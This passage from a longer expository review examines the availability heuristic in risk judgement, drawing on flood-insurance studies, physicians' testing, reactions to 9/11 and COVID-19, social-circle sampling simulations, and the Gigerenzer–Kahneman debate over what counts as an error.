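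Past damage was a better predictor of who had insurance. In flood areas, 48% of owners who had never suffered damage had a policy, compared with 83% of those who had lost more than $10,000 before buying one. These percentages are much higher than in the population because the researchers deliberately oversampled policyholders. Oversampling does not distort the ratio of the odds, and the odds of being insured were about five times as high after heavy damage. If 10% of owners without damage in these areas had insurance, the same odds ratio would imply that about 37% of those with heavy damage did.

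Sales records fit the interviews. A flood struck three sampled towns in New Jersey on 2 and 3 August 1973. Agents there sold 783 policies that year, 508 of them in August and September.

Experiencing a milder disaster could reassure people. In September 1971, a man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement and decided that "this is probably as high as it will ever get". He decided that he needed insurance only after Tropical Storm Agnes severely damaged his property nine months later.

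Having insurance was also linked to knowing someone with a policy. An owner who thought floods were a serious hazard and knew a policyholder was 55 percentage points more likely to be insured than one who thought the hazard unimportant and knew no policyholder. Among people who knew no policyholder, thinking floods were serious made little difference. The interviews did not establish whether owners knew of a policyholder before buying insurance, since people who have just bought a policy may talk about it and so discover that their friends have one. The researchers thought the conversations usually came before the purchase, but they based this on studies of how people adopt new products, not on dates from their own survey.

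### Simon's use of the study

In his Nobel lecture, Simon used these findings against a common defence of expected utility theory, that people choose as if they had calculated expected utilities even though they do not. He argued that the homeowners had not chosen this way, so the theory was wrong about their choices as well as how they made them.

The table supports him for the owners who gave figures. Many could not, and the time and effort of finding out is an unconvincing explanation, though an economist might offer it, much as Stigler had for shopping for a car. Most of the uninsured in flood areas had never thought about buying a policy, and finding out was easy. One man who had lived in Bakersfield, California, for 26 years without asking about earthquake insurance learned the price in one call to his agent on the morning of a group interview.

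Simon did not mention past damage or acquaintances in that passage, or cite the study as evidence that people rely on local information. Kunreuther and colleagues interpreted the study that way themselves, using a three-stage model based on bounded rationality. An owner must first see the hazard as a problem, often after being flooded, and then learn about insurance, often from a friend, before using a simple rule to decide whether to buy it.

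Slovic, Lichtenstein and others from the Oregon research on causes of death designed laboratory experiments to test the last stage. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, describe two kinds. In one, people considered a series of gambles, each with a stated chance of losing a stated amount, and could buy insurance against the loss. In the other, they spent five hours running a simulated farm, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to their earnings in the game.

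Someone who dislikes risk should care most about insuring against rare, ruinous losses. Participants instead preferred to insure against small, likely losses, even when the premium and the average loss were the same. They knew the odds, so the small samples that lead people to neglect rare events in the gambling experiments cannot explain this preference. The researchers suggested that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and ignore dangers whose probability falls below some threshold. People took the risk of a flood more seriously when it was described as a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years than as the equivalent 1% chance each year.

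Two decades later, Kunreuther still found that most people went without disaster insurance because they believed disasters would not happen to them, according to the US National Science Foundation press release *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997).

### How long the effect of a flood lasts

The 1974 interviews recorded each owner's situation once. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed whole communities for up to 28 years, using records of all American flood insurance policies from 1980 to 2007. The government set premiums by flood zone and did not raise them for owners who had been flooded, so price changes cannot explain changes in sales. Gallagher compared the number of policies per person before and after floods that led the president to declare a disaster, allowing for lasting differences between communities and yearly changes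 in each state.

Flood insurance sales did not change in the years before a flood. In the year of the flood, the number of policies per person rose by 8%, and a year later it peaked at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Another flood produced the same rise and fall. The effect is modest, since a community with 100 policies would gain about nine and then lose them.

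Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should not have changed an informed owner's estimate of the risk much. If a place has had three large floods in 50 years, an owner who counts every year equally puts the chance of a flood at 6% a year. If another flood comes the next year, the estimate rises to 7.8%, and after nine dry years it is still 6.7%. Another owner also starts at 6% but gives each year only 80% as much weight as the one after it. A flood raises this owner's estimate to about 25%, and nine dry years reduce it to about 3%.

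Gallagher simulated both kinds of owner using each county's real flood history. Owners who discounted older floods could reproduce the sharp rise and fast fall in the sales records, but owners who counted every year equally could not. Discounting would be sensible if the risk were changing, for example because new buildings upstream sent more water down the river. Gallagher assumed that the risk was constant over the period, and found no sign that floods in one year made floods in the next more likely.

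Owners could discount old floods because they forget them, or because they moved to the area after those floods. About 5.5% of a typical county's residents were newcomers each year, and a simulation in which owners counted only the floods since their arrival also fitted the records of policy sales. Owners would then be relying on a short sample of local information, without forgetting anything. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The gain in policies after a flood disappeared faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But if newcomers reacted most, counties with more people moving in should also have had larger gains, and they did not.

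The availability heuristic also predicts a rise and fall, because a recent flood is easier to recall than an old one. The records do not include whether the owners who cancelled had stayed or moved away, so they cannot be used to separate this explanation from the others. In a summary of the research, Gallagher (2014) contrasted floods with a cluster of cancer cases, for which another economist had found that people's reactions fitted the equal-weight model. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas the floods were spread over decades, which suggests that people use recent information well and old information badly.

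### Owners who had to buy

People in high-risk areas who receive federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance, so some purchases after a disaster are not voluntary. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, Kousky (2017) examined how much of the rise in policies after hurricanes this rule explains in states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Her article in the magazine Resources, *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, reports that the number of policies rose by a little over 7% the year after a hurricane passed through a county, and that the effect was gone within three years. When she excluded policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise was only 1.5%.

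This makes the rise in flooded places much weaker evidence about memory or belief. Gallagher had calculated that 97% of all flood policies were voluntary, but a 9% rise is small compared with the total, so even a few compulsory policies could make up much of it if they were concentrated in places that had just flooded.

*The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* found that flood insurance take-up rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster, but the increase had disappeared after five years. The increase was larger when there had also been a flood the year before, and larger for main homes than for other properties. Owners probably remember a flood better if they lived through it, which could explain this last difference. But federal repair grants go only to main homes and require recipients to buy flood insurance, which could also explain it.

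The rise in insurance policies after a flood does not always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, matched maps of flooding to individual buildings. An earlier version, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), gives the setting as New York after Hurricane Sandy. Inside the official flood zone, the increase in policies vanished after three years. Just outside it, where insurance is entirely voluntary, the increase lasted. Owners there probably learned more from the flood, because the official maps had placed them outside the danger area and the water reached beyond it. If so, their response to the experience was sensible.

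House prices provide another test, since a buyer who fears floods should offer less. After Hurricane Sandy, undamaged houses in New York's flood zones sold for up to 8% less than houses in safer areas. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), a study of Italian mortgages, found that a long local history of flooding affected house prices but the 2023 floods in Emilia-Romagna did not. This does not fit a simple version of availability in which the latest flood always counts most.

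### Floods on television and among friends

Owners in places that did not flood are not required to buy insurance as a condition of disaster aid, so their choices are better evidence of how people judge flood risk than those of flooded owners. Gallagher compared unflooded communities in the same local television market as a flooded community with unflooded communities in other markets. Stations broadcast more than three times as many flood stories in markets with a flood as in other markets. In the year of the flood, insurance policies per person rose by 7.9% in flooded communities and by 3.1% in unflooded communities in the same market. The increase in the unflooded communities lasted about five years.

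Television markets can be large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles), so Gallagher could separate the effect of seeing a flood on the news from the effect of living near it. Unflooded communities in the same market reacted equally whether the flood was near or far. Outside the market, only communities in the county closest to the flood showed a clear reaction. Communities also reacted no more strongly when the flood hit the county whose past floods most resembled their own. Owners who updated their estimates of the risk sensibly would have given that county more weight. The lack of any such difference is the study's best evidence for availability.

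Television reports of ruined houses may simply remind viewers that ordinary home insurance does not cover flooding, so their effect on flood insurance sales does not prove that the reports made people think floods were more common. This could also explain why the news affects these sales when people's estimates of death rates hardly seem to follow it.

Friends' experiences may have a similar effect. Insurance Journal (2024) describes a study of hurricanes Harvey and Irma, which struck the United States in 2017. The researchers measured ties between areas with an index of Facebook friendships. Flood insurance increased more in counties with more ties to the flooded areas, even when those counties were far away, and new policies increased more than renewals. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the hurricanes led to about 250,000 extra policies in flooded counties and 81,000 in unflooded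 ones over three years, and the researchers found no sign that people had bought too much insurance.

These are county figures, so they cannot show that the buyers were the people with friends in Texas or Florida. Counties with many such ties may also resemble the flooded ones in other ways, such as being on the coast. *Temporal dynamics of social media impact on flood insurance take-up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between social media activity and insurance depends on when the activity occurs relative to a flood.

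### Doctors after a pulmonary embolism

Doctors, unlike most homeowners, have training and see many cases. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can kill. Its main symptom, shortness of breath, has many more common causes, so doctors have to decide whom to test. Dan Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied 7,370 emergency doctors in American veterans' hospitals and 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath.

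Doctors tested 9% of these patients on average. In the ten days after a doctor had a patient with an embolism, that doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one extra test for every 70 patients. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days.

Embolisms are not contagious, so one patient's embolism gives a doctor almost no information about whether the next patient has one. A doctor who had learned something useful from the case, such as an easily missed symptom, would presumably not forget it in ten days. Availability therefore explains the short-lived rise in testing better than sensible updating does, though a doctor may also fear the embarrassment of missing a second case. The effect is small, and the testing rate does not show whether the extra tests were wasteful or found clots that doctors would otherwise have missed.

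### Friends in places with COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody had good statistics, and friends in badly affected places were a useful source of information. In *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior* (2020), Bailey, Johnston and colleagues used anonymised Facebook data to compare similar Americans whose friends lived in different places. They measured the number of cases where each person's friends lived and whether the person stayed at home on a given day.

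People whose friends lived in harder-hit areas stayed at home more. Those whose friends' exposure was one standard deviation higher were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to stay at home. As the outbreak moved around the country, the people whose friends' exposure increased most cut their movements the most. They were also more likely to post in support of distancing and less likely to join groups that wanted to reopen the economy.

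Because the virus hit different cities at different times, the pattern is less likely to arise only because cautious people had friends in the cities hit early. But friends can change behaviour without changing beliefs about risk, for example by making someone ashamed to go to a party. The reaction may also have been entirely reasonable, unlike the doctors', since a virus that has reached a friend's city is likely to reach one's own.

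### Driving after 11 September

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, asked whether some of them had died on the roads instead. He compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years, and estimated that about 350 more people had died than expected, which is more than were killed aboard the four hijacked planes.

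About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so 350 extra deaths in three months is an increase of about 3%. An increase that small could have other causes. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found no national rise in driving that would account for the extra deaths. They did find more fatal crashes in the Northeast, near the attacks, and more alcohol or drug citations in connection with those crashes. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

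Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing states. Driving increased more in states close to New York and in states with plenty of roads and cars, and fatal crashes increased more where driving did. The two explanations can both be right. However, the pattern may not generalise to other countries. López-Rousseau (2005) found that Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid bombings of March 2004, but neither driving nor fatal crashes increased.

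Even if Gigerenzer's estimate is right, it does not show that people thought hijackings were common. They may have avoided flying because they dreaded such a death, however unlikely, or because they did not want to wait in long queues at airport security. It is also not a clear case of reliance on local information, since nearly everyone had seen the attacks on television and few had known anyone involved.

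### Availability cascades

Television repeatedly showed the attacks, and repetition can itself make a danger seem more likely. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this effect can reinforce itself. People who hear about a danger find it easy to recall, so they think it more likely and talk about it. Others take the talk as evidence, and some repeat it because they do not want to seem callous or ignorant. Journalists and politicians respond to the public's concern, and their attention gives people more examples to recall. Kuran and Sunstein called people who start or steer this process for their own ends "availability entrepreneurs".

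Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported an environmental group's claim that Alar could give children cancer. Frightened parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer soon withdrew the chemical from use on food. Kuran and Sunstein, who used this as one of their cases, argued that the danger had been greatly exaggerated.

Critics can point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency had already decided that Alar carried some risk of cancer and was moving to ban it. On that view, the publicity only sped up the ban. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so rapid and widespread public concern does not show that the concern is mistaken. Slovic has added that the public may reasonably want more protection from some deaths than from others. Someone who dreads sharks more than lightning may know that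 lightning kills far more people.

The fear of poisoned Halloween sweets is more clearly mistaken. In a 1985 poll, 60% of American parents feared that tampering with sweets would harm their children. The sociologist Joel Best searched newspapers from 1958 onwards and found fewer than 90 incidents that might have been real tampering. Officials at first blamed strangers for five children's deaths, but investigators did not confirm this in any of the cases.

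Kuran and Sunstein's theory is harder to test than the claim that people buy more insurance after a flood. They relied on case histories and could choose them knowing how each had turned out. A proper test would also need to include scares that died out immediately, and these leave few records.

### What came to mind

Field records have two advantages over questionnaires and laboratory tasks. People give up money, time or comfort when they make the choices recorded, and the samples are large enough to detect effects as small as the one Ly found, which an experiment with a hundred doctors would almost certainly miss.

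Insurance and hospital records do not show why people acted. An owner who buys a policy after a flood may be remembering the water, following a rule about disaster aid or responding to a salesman's call, and the sale is recorded the same way in each case. Kunreuther's group interviews came closest to asking people what they were thinking, and several owners talked about their own floods. But people who explain a decision years later may give the reason that now seems most sensible.

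Researchers could ask the same homeowners every year which floods they remember and which people they know have been flooded, then match the answers to their insurance records. If people judge risk by the cases they can recall, owners who still remember a flood clearly should keep their insurance longer than neighbours who suffered the same damage but no longer think about it.

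## How accurate local information is, and what counts as an error

A person who remembers every death among the people they know can still misjudge which causes of death are common, because they know few people and those people are not a random sample of the population.

### Counting deaths among 150 people

Suppose a German woman has 150 acquaintances, and over ten years she hears about every death among them and its cause. Hertwig and colleagues give average figures of 11,670 suicides and 800 homicides a year for Germany in the late 1990s, when about 82 million people lived there. If her acquaintances are a random draw from the population, the number of suicides she can expect among them is

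150 × 10 × 11,670 ÷ 82,000,000 ≈ 0.21

The same calculation gives about 0.015 homicides. She has an 80% chance of knowing equal numbers of suicide and homicide victims, nearly always zero, in which case her acquaintances cannot help her decide which cause of death is more common. She has a 19% chance of knowing more suicide victims and a 1% chance of knowing more homicide victims.

About one person in five can answer from their own acquaintances, and about 94% of those people will be right. If everyone else guesses, 59% of the whole group will be right. To have a 95% chance of knowing more suicides than homicides, the woman would have to follow about 2,600 people for ten years.

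She is also unlikely to hear every cause of death, because some families keep a suicide private. If she learned of only half the suicides, her chance of being able to answer would fall from 20% to 11%, and her answers would be right 88% of the time instead of 94%.

More common causes of death give people more evidence, but they also mislead more people. Stroke killed 47,276 Germans a year and diabetes 21,820, so the woman can expect 0.86 deaths from stroke and 0.40 from diabetes. She has a 61% chance of being able to choose which is more common, but when she can, she will be right only 73% of the time, because diabetes kills nearly half as many people as stroke.

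If 100 people with separate social circles pooled what they knew, they could expect to know of about 21 suicides and one or two homicides, which would leave little doubt that suicide is more common. The typical estimates from Hertwig and colleagues' participants were 1,603 suicides and 1,000 homicides a year. Participants had the order right, but their estimates made suicide only 1.6 times as common as homicide, when it was nearly 15 times as common.

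### Circles that are not random

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed postcards to 10 million people asking how they would vote for president, and 2.2 million replied. Alfred Landon led by more than two to one in the early returns, but Franklin Roosevelt won by 27.7 million votes to 16.7 million. Pachur and colleagues explain that the magazine had polled its own readers and people who owned cars or telephones, and millions of Roosevelt's supporters were too poor to be among them. George Gallup predicted the landslide from at most 5,000 replies.

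Unlike the magazine's sample, Gallup's was representative. Larger samples reduce errors from chance, but not errors from asking the wrong people. Someone's acquaintances are more like the magazine's readers than like Gallup's sample, because people mostly know others of their own age, class and town.

If the people someone knows are not representative of the country, knowing more of them can make an error about national risks more likely. Suppose that in one district homicide kills 20 in every 100,000 residents a year and suicide kills 10, the same ratio as in Puerto Rico, while suicide is more common in the country as a whole. If residents each knew 150 local people for ten years, 33% would see a difference in frequency between the two causes, and 68% of those would conclude that homicide is more common, which is true of their district but not of the country. If they each knew 1,500 people,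 85% would see a difference, and 80% of those would choose homicide.

Age biases what people know about illness in particular. The Basel students described earlier had known more than four times as many people who died by suicide as who died of diabetes, although diabetes killed more people in Switzerland. Diseases also cluster by place. In *Intuitive judgments of social statistics*, Pachur and colleagues mention leukaemia near nuclear installations and higher rates of illness in underserved areas.

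The same paper tested whether young people know their own age group better than the country as a whole. Participants judged which of two sports had more club members in Germany. Their answers matched membership among people aged 27 and younger 64.3% of the time and membership in the whole population 62.9% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pachur and colleagues add that even a real bias of this kind might be useful, since people mostly deal with others like themselves.

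### Simulations of a limited search

Pachur and colleagues tested whether it is wise to consult as much of a biased circle as possible, using a simulated population of 2,500 people on a 50-by-50 grid. Each person belonged to at most one of ten categories, as people might each have one favourite soft drink. For each of the 45 possible pairs of categories, a simulated person had to say which was more common in the whole population. She could consult up to 41 people: herself, her 4 nearest neighbours, the next 8 and the next 28.

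The researchers compared two rules. One counts all 41 people. The other is an early, simpler form of the social-circle model. It starts with the person herself, moves outwards one circle at a time and stops at the first circle where one category outnumbers the other. A person who found no difference guessed.

The population also varied in the sizes of its ten categories and in where their members lived. The sizes either declined evenly or were skewed, with a few categories very common and most rare. Members of a category were either scattered at random or clustered to a medium or high degree.

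| Where members lived | Sizes of categories | Right when counting all 41 | Right when stopping early | People consulted when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Even | 83.1% | 75.2% | 12 |
| Scattered | Skewed | 81.7% | 76.3% | 16 |
| Medium clustering | Even | 69.4% | 68.3% | 19 |
| Medium clustering | Skewed | 71.9% | 70.4% | 21 |
| High clustering | Even | 61.2% | 61.1% | 25 |
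| High clustering | Skewed | 66.2% | 65.9% | 25 |

Counting everyone was clearly better when members lived scattered. When they were highly clustered, it made almost no difference, because people who live near each other are alike and asking more of them adds little information. Both rules did badly in that case and left nearly half the pairs to guesswork.

People who stop early do better when category sizes are skewed, because they can usually answer only the easy questions from a small sample. A simulated person who consults only herself can answer only the pairs that include her own category, about a fifth of all pairs. She answered about 83% of these correctly when sizes were skewed and about 69% when they were even. In a skewed population she probably belongs to one of the few large categories, and a large category is easy to tell from a small one. Two rare categories usually remain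 tied until she consults a larger circle, where chance matters less.

Pachur and colleagues also tried fixed samples of 1 to 500 people. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, sooner when sizes were skewed. The rule that stops early did better than a fixed sample of the same average size, because it samples more people only when the first few have not given an answer. Schulze and Pachur draw the same conclusion for populations that are both skewed and clustered, which they think are common in real life.

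Tests with real data also found little difference between the rules. For deaths from cancer in Switzerland, counting all the cases people recalled gave the right answer 71.4% of the time, and stopping early gave it 71.9% of the time, leaving out pairs on which a rule gave no answer. For German sports clubs, the figures were 58% and 57%. The rule that stopped early used about half as many cases in the sports study, yet it gave the same answer as the full count 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that sports were harder because members of a club know one another, so rowers are overrepresented among a rower's friends.

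The simulations apply better to soft drinks and sports than to causes of death. Nearly every simulated person belonged to one of the ten categories, so 41 people provided plenty of cases. But the woman with 150 acquaintances can expect only 0.2 suicides among them in ten years. A rule for stopping early saves her hardly any effort, because she will usually search her whole circle and find nothing.

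Simulations like these test a rule's ecological rationality, or how well it fits its environment, which Simon illustrated with a pair of scissors. Stopping early was right 76% of the time in one simulated population and 61% in another, so it makes little sense to call the rule accurate or inaccurate without specifying the population. But the person using it cannot easily tell which kind of population she lives in. A rower would have to know how common rowing is elsewhere to discover that her circle is unrepresentative, and that is what she was trying to estimate.

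Kahneman doubted that people need frugal rules at all. Collins reports in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind* that Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* mentions Gigerenzer only in the notes and the index. In the one substantial note, Kahneman argued that the mind can be fast without ignoring information because it can handle a great deal at once. This objection is weaker against the rules for searching a social circle, because people recall their acquaintances one after another.

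### The exchange of 1996

That note was a late and mild contribution to a long dispute. Gigerenzer (1991) had argued that many of the errors psychologists attributed to heuristics were not errors. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that he had misrepresented their work. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered them in the same issue of *Psychological Review*.

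Gigerenzer complained that terms such as "availability" were labels rather than explanations, and that researchers could fit one of them to almost any result. When people ignored a base rate, researchers usually attributed it to representativeness, or judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. When people relied too much on a base rate, researchers could say those people had anchored on it. He wanted models precise enough to predict when people would go wrong, and he warned that a theory can fail by being "indeterminate" as well as wrong.

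Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure a heuristic without first defining it exactly. In one of their experiments, some people ranked occupations by how well each matched a personality sketch, and others ranked them by how likely the person described was to have each job. The two rankings were nearly identical. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that psychologists had long found general rules of visual perception useful, although those rules do not predict what people will see in every picture.

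Later work on availability has partly supported both sides. Researchers who wrote the heuristic as formulas found that two versions failed on letter frequencies, while counting cases among acquaintances did well on cancers. As Gigerenzer had said, they could not have learned this from the vague version. But Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, who worked out the more successful formula at the Berlin research centre Gigerenzer led, were developing Tversky and Kahneman's own idea.

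Gigerenzer also objected to the norms researchers use to decide that an answer is wrong. His main example was Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and cares deeply about discrimination. When asked which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this a fallacy because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable than the first.

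Gigerenzer gave two reasons for doubting that it is a fallacy to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, and so would not apply it to one woman's job. People may also understand the words differently from the researchers. "Probable" can mean plausible, and between 20% and 50% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. When researchers ask how many women in a group like Linda fit each description, the share of people who make the mistake falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

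Kahneman and Tversky replied that asking for numbers helps people only when they can compare the two descriptions. They asked some Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists, and 64% gave consistent answers. Other students saw only one description, and typically answered 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer replied that no single student had contradicted herself. Kahneman and Tversky had already compared this objection to saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient took both drugs.

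Their comparison is good. If two groups drawn from the same students give estimates that cannot both be right, the students' way of answering must be inaccurate for at least one of the descriptions, whatever any one student said. The objection about single events does not apply, because the question was about numbers of women. Gigerenzer's point about the meaning of words is still a fair criticism of the original version.

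Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about what people learn from experience. He had suggested that a doctor in a society without writing could learn from her own patients how often a symptom signals a disease. Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and were told the right answer after each. One disease was three times as common as the other, but participants then judged what each symptom signalled as if the two were equally common. Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had concluded that people underused base rates rather than ignored them, and that a later replication had found no conclusive evidence of neglect.

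### What each side used as its standard

Kahneman and Tversky used more than one standard for what counts as an error. In the Linda problem, they tested whether people's judgements were logically consistent. In questions about letter frequency, famous names and the number of African countries in the United Nations, they compared answers with the true figures. They stressed that only 2 of the 12 biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer counted 13 biases, 5 of them with examples of that kind. By either count, his objection to single-event probabilities does not apply to most of the biases, including the errors in estimating frequencies, which are relevant to judgements about causes of death.

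Gigerenzer (2001) argued that researchers have to analyse a problem, including the group of cases people have in mind, before deciding what the right answer is. Kahneman and Tversky had accused him of "normative agnosticism", or refusing to call any judgement about a single event wrong. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* defends him against this charge. It interprets him as accepting that such judgements can be held to standards, but objecting that psychologists took their own standards for granted.

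For the question about suicide and homicide, a researcher therefore has to say which population the question is about, as the Oregon researchers did. Both sides would then check answers against the official record of deaths, but they might still disagree about what an error reveals. Kahneman and Tversky would look for the feature of memory that produced it. Gigerenzer would ask whether the rule behind it usually works, and whether the researchers had picked an unusual pair of causes of death.

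Gigerenzer had argued that people seem too confident in their knowledge because researchers pick misleading questions, and that this overconfidence would disappear if the questions were a fair sample. Kahneman and Tversky cited studies with randomly chosen questions in which people were still overconfident when the questions were hard. They called the remaining disagreement about confidence "normative, not descriptive", because they thought that people's stated probabilities should match how often they are right, and that Gigerenzer was unwilling to apply this standard.

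### Mistaken beliefs that lead to good decisions

A different standard is how well a person uses limited time and mental effort. Under this standard, a systematic mistake about frequency can be worth making if avoiding it would take too much time or effort, or lead to worse decisions. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, applied this standard to the availability heuristic. In their method, resource-rational analysis, the researcher specifies a mind's goal and limits, works out the best strategy within those limits and compares it with what people do.

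Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's main example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. A player has a five-in-six chance of a small thrill and a one-in-six chance of death, which they count as a billion times as bad as the thrill is good. Suppose someone decides whether to play by imagining a few games, with each outcome as likely to come to mind as it is to happen. They would have to imagine 51 games to have at least a 99.99% chance of thinking of death and therefore refusing. If a short ride without a helmet had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, they would have to imagine nearly 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the accident at least once.

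Lieder and colleagues worked out which outcomes a person should imagine if they have time for only a few. The best rule makes the chance that an outcome comes to mind proportional to

probability of the outcome × distance of its value from the average

Death in Russian roulette is so much worse than the alternative that it comes to mind first more than 99.99% of the time, so imagining one game is enough to make the right decision. The person then has to give each extreme outcome less weight, because they thought of it too often, but this correction is incomplete when they have imagined only a few outcomes. Someone who imagined one game, saw only death, and treats that game as a sample will believe that death is certain, when its chance is one in six.

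Statisticians split the error of an estimate into bias, which pushes every estimate in the same direction, and variance, which scatters estimates around their average. People who imagine outcomes in proportion to their true odds have no bias but high variance, because nearly all of them will overlook a rare disaster and a few will give it far too much weight. Thinking about extremes too often introduces some bias but reduces variance by much more. Lieder and colleagues conclude that people with limited time should accept less accurate beliefs to make better decisions.

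To test whether people do this, they asked Americans recruited online how many adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, ranging from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. Excluding people who had failed attention checks left 78 participants. Participants tended to overestimate more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and suicide by a factor of 9, but slightly underestimated headaches.

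This survey is weak evidence for the theory. The most extreme events on the list are rare and the mildest are common, so regression toward the mean would also produce the correlation. Participants rated murder and suicide almost equally extreme (both 93% to the nearest point), so extremity cannot explain why they overestimated one so much more than the other. The Oregon students had underestimated homicide by more than half. The two studies' results may differ because the Oregon researchers used geometric means.

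Gambling experiments by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, which Lieder and colleagues cite, provide better evidence. People remembered the best and worst pay-offs more often than moderate pay-offs that had occurred just as often, so rarity cannot explain the difference. However, the stakes were far lower than in Russian roulette.

### Objections to the third standard

Lieder and colleagues admit that they did not measure how much time or effort it takes to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little, people could imagine so many outcomes that their biases should be much smaller than they are. The researchers therefore claim only that the biases could be an efficient use of a limited mind. Their model also fails to reproduce some known patterns in how people choose between gambles with stated odds.

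In a 2020 commentary on the method, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that limits on computation do not fully explain the limits of human thinking. The method also risks circular reasoning, because a researcher who can choose the goal, the limits, and the assumed time and effort of thinking can probably find some combination that makes a given bias efficient. The theory of satisficing has the same problem. Measuring the time and effort separately would remove this risk.

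Gigerenzer has objected more generally to treating bounded rationality as the search for the best strategy under constraints, much as Simon objected to Stigler's theory of search. Lieder and colleagues can answer that the person in their model does not have to work out the best strategy, because it arises from the way strong emotions make extreme events easier to remember. They also note that their strategy for choosing between two options consists of imagining a few events and counting which option does better, which resembles Gigerenzer's simple rules.

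The model does need some information, however, because memory can favour extreme events only if the person has experienced or heard of them and has correctly judged how extreme they are. A homeowner who has never seen a flood and doesn't know that his insurance excludes flood damage will not imagine that loss, however large it could be.

The newest work on gambles gives a different account of which outcomes come to mind. In Heilprin's 2026 example, someone who recalls five outcomes of a gamble with a 10% chance of 32 points has a 41% chance of recalling the 32 at least once. If they followed the rule of Lieder and colleagues, using the sure 3 points as the average, they would have a 52% chance of recalling the 32 each time and a 97% chance of recalling it at least once.

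Researchers could test this difference by asking people which outcomes they recall before they choose. Existing studies of choices conflict and do not settle it.

### Whether people allow for how their sample arose

Even a person with a good memory and plenty of time can go wrong by treating a biased sample as a fair one. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of Samples!* (2000) that this is the main source of many errors usually attributed to heuristics. In his view, people use the information they have fairly well, but they seldom ask how they got it or correct for any bias this introduced. He later called this "metacognitive myopia", or short-sightedness about the source of one's own information.

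He and his colleagues tested the idea with a problem about breast cancer. Suppose that 1% of women screened have cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and about 10% of those without. Only about 8% of women with a positive result have cancer. But if someone looks up the records of 50 women with cancer and 50 without, about 45 will have a positive result and 40 of those will have cancer, so the chance of cancer after a positive result will seem to be 89%. In the experiments, participants who drew cases by whether the women had cancer gave estimates that were far too high. Those who drew cases by test result, which gives a fair sample of women with a positive mammogram, gave much more accurate estimates.

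These participants had chosen the cases themselves, so they had enough information to realise that half of their sample had cancer because they had looked for people with cancer. Their error is hard to excuse under any of the three standards. In a 1980 study by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, people watched an interview with a prison guard who was either humane or brutal. Their opinions of prison guards in general shifted towards their impression of that guard, and it made little difference whether the researchers had told them he was typical or highly unusual.

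Other evidence suggests that people sometimes allow for the source of their information. Pachur and colleagues doubt that a carpenter who works with other carpenters concludes that carpenters are very common. They cite a 2004 study by Oppenheimer, who found that people discount how familiar something seems when the reason for the familiarity is obvious, as with the surnames of famous people. Pachur's 2024 finding that estimates of death rates do not follow news coverage may be another example.

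People probably find some kinds of correction easier than others. Readers can easily see that newspapers print murders because murders are unusual. But to correct for having young friends, a student needs to know how causes of death change with age, and if she knew that, she would hardly need to consult her friends. So a failure to correct is a clear mistake in Fiedler's experiments, but it may be unavoidable for someone judging a disease by the people she knows.

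Guay and colleagues' 2025 analysis suggests that people move uncertain answers towards a typical size. They can do this without knowing about the bias, but it cannot correct the order of two causes of death if their social circle has them the wrong way round. A Basel student who has known four people who died by suicide and one who died of diabetes may narrow the gap between the two estimates but will still say that suicide kills more people.

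### Disagreements about facts and about standards

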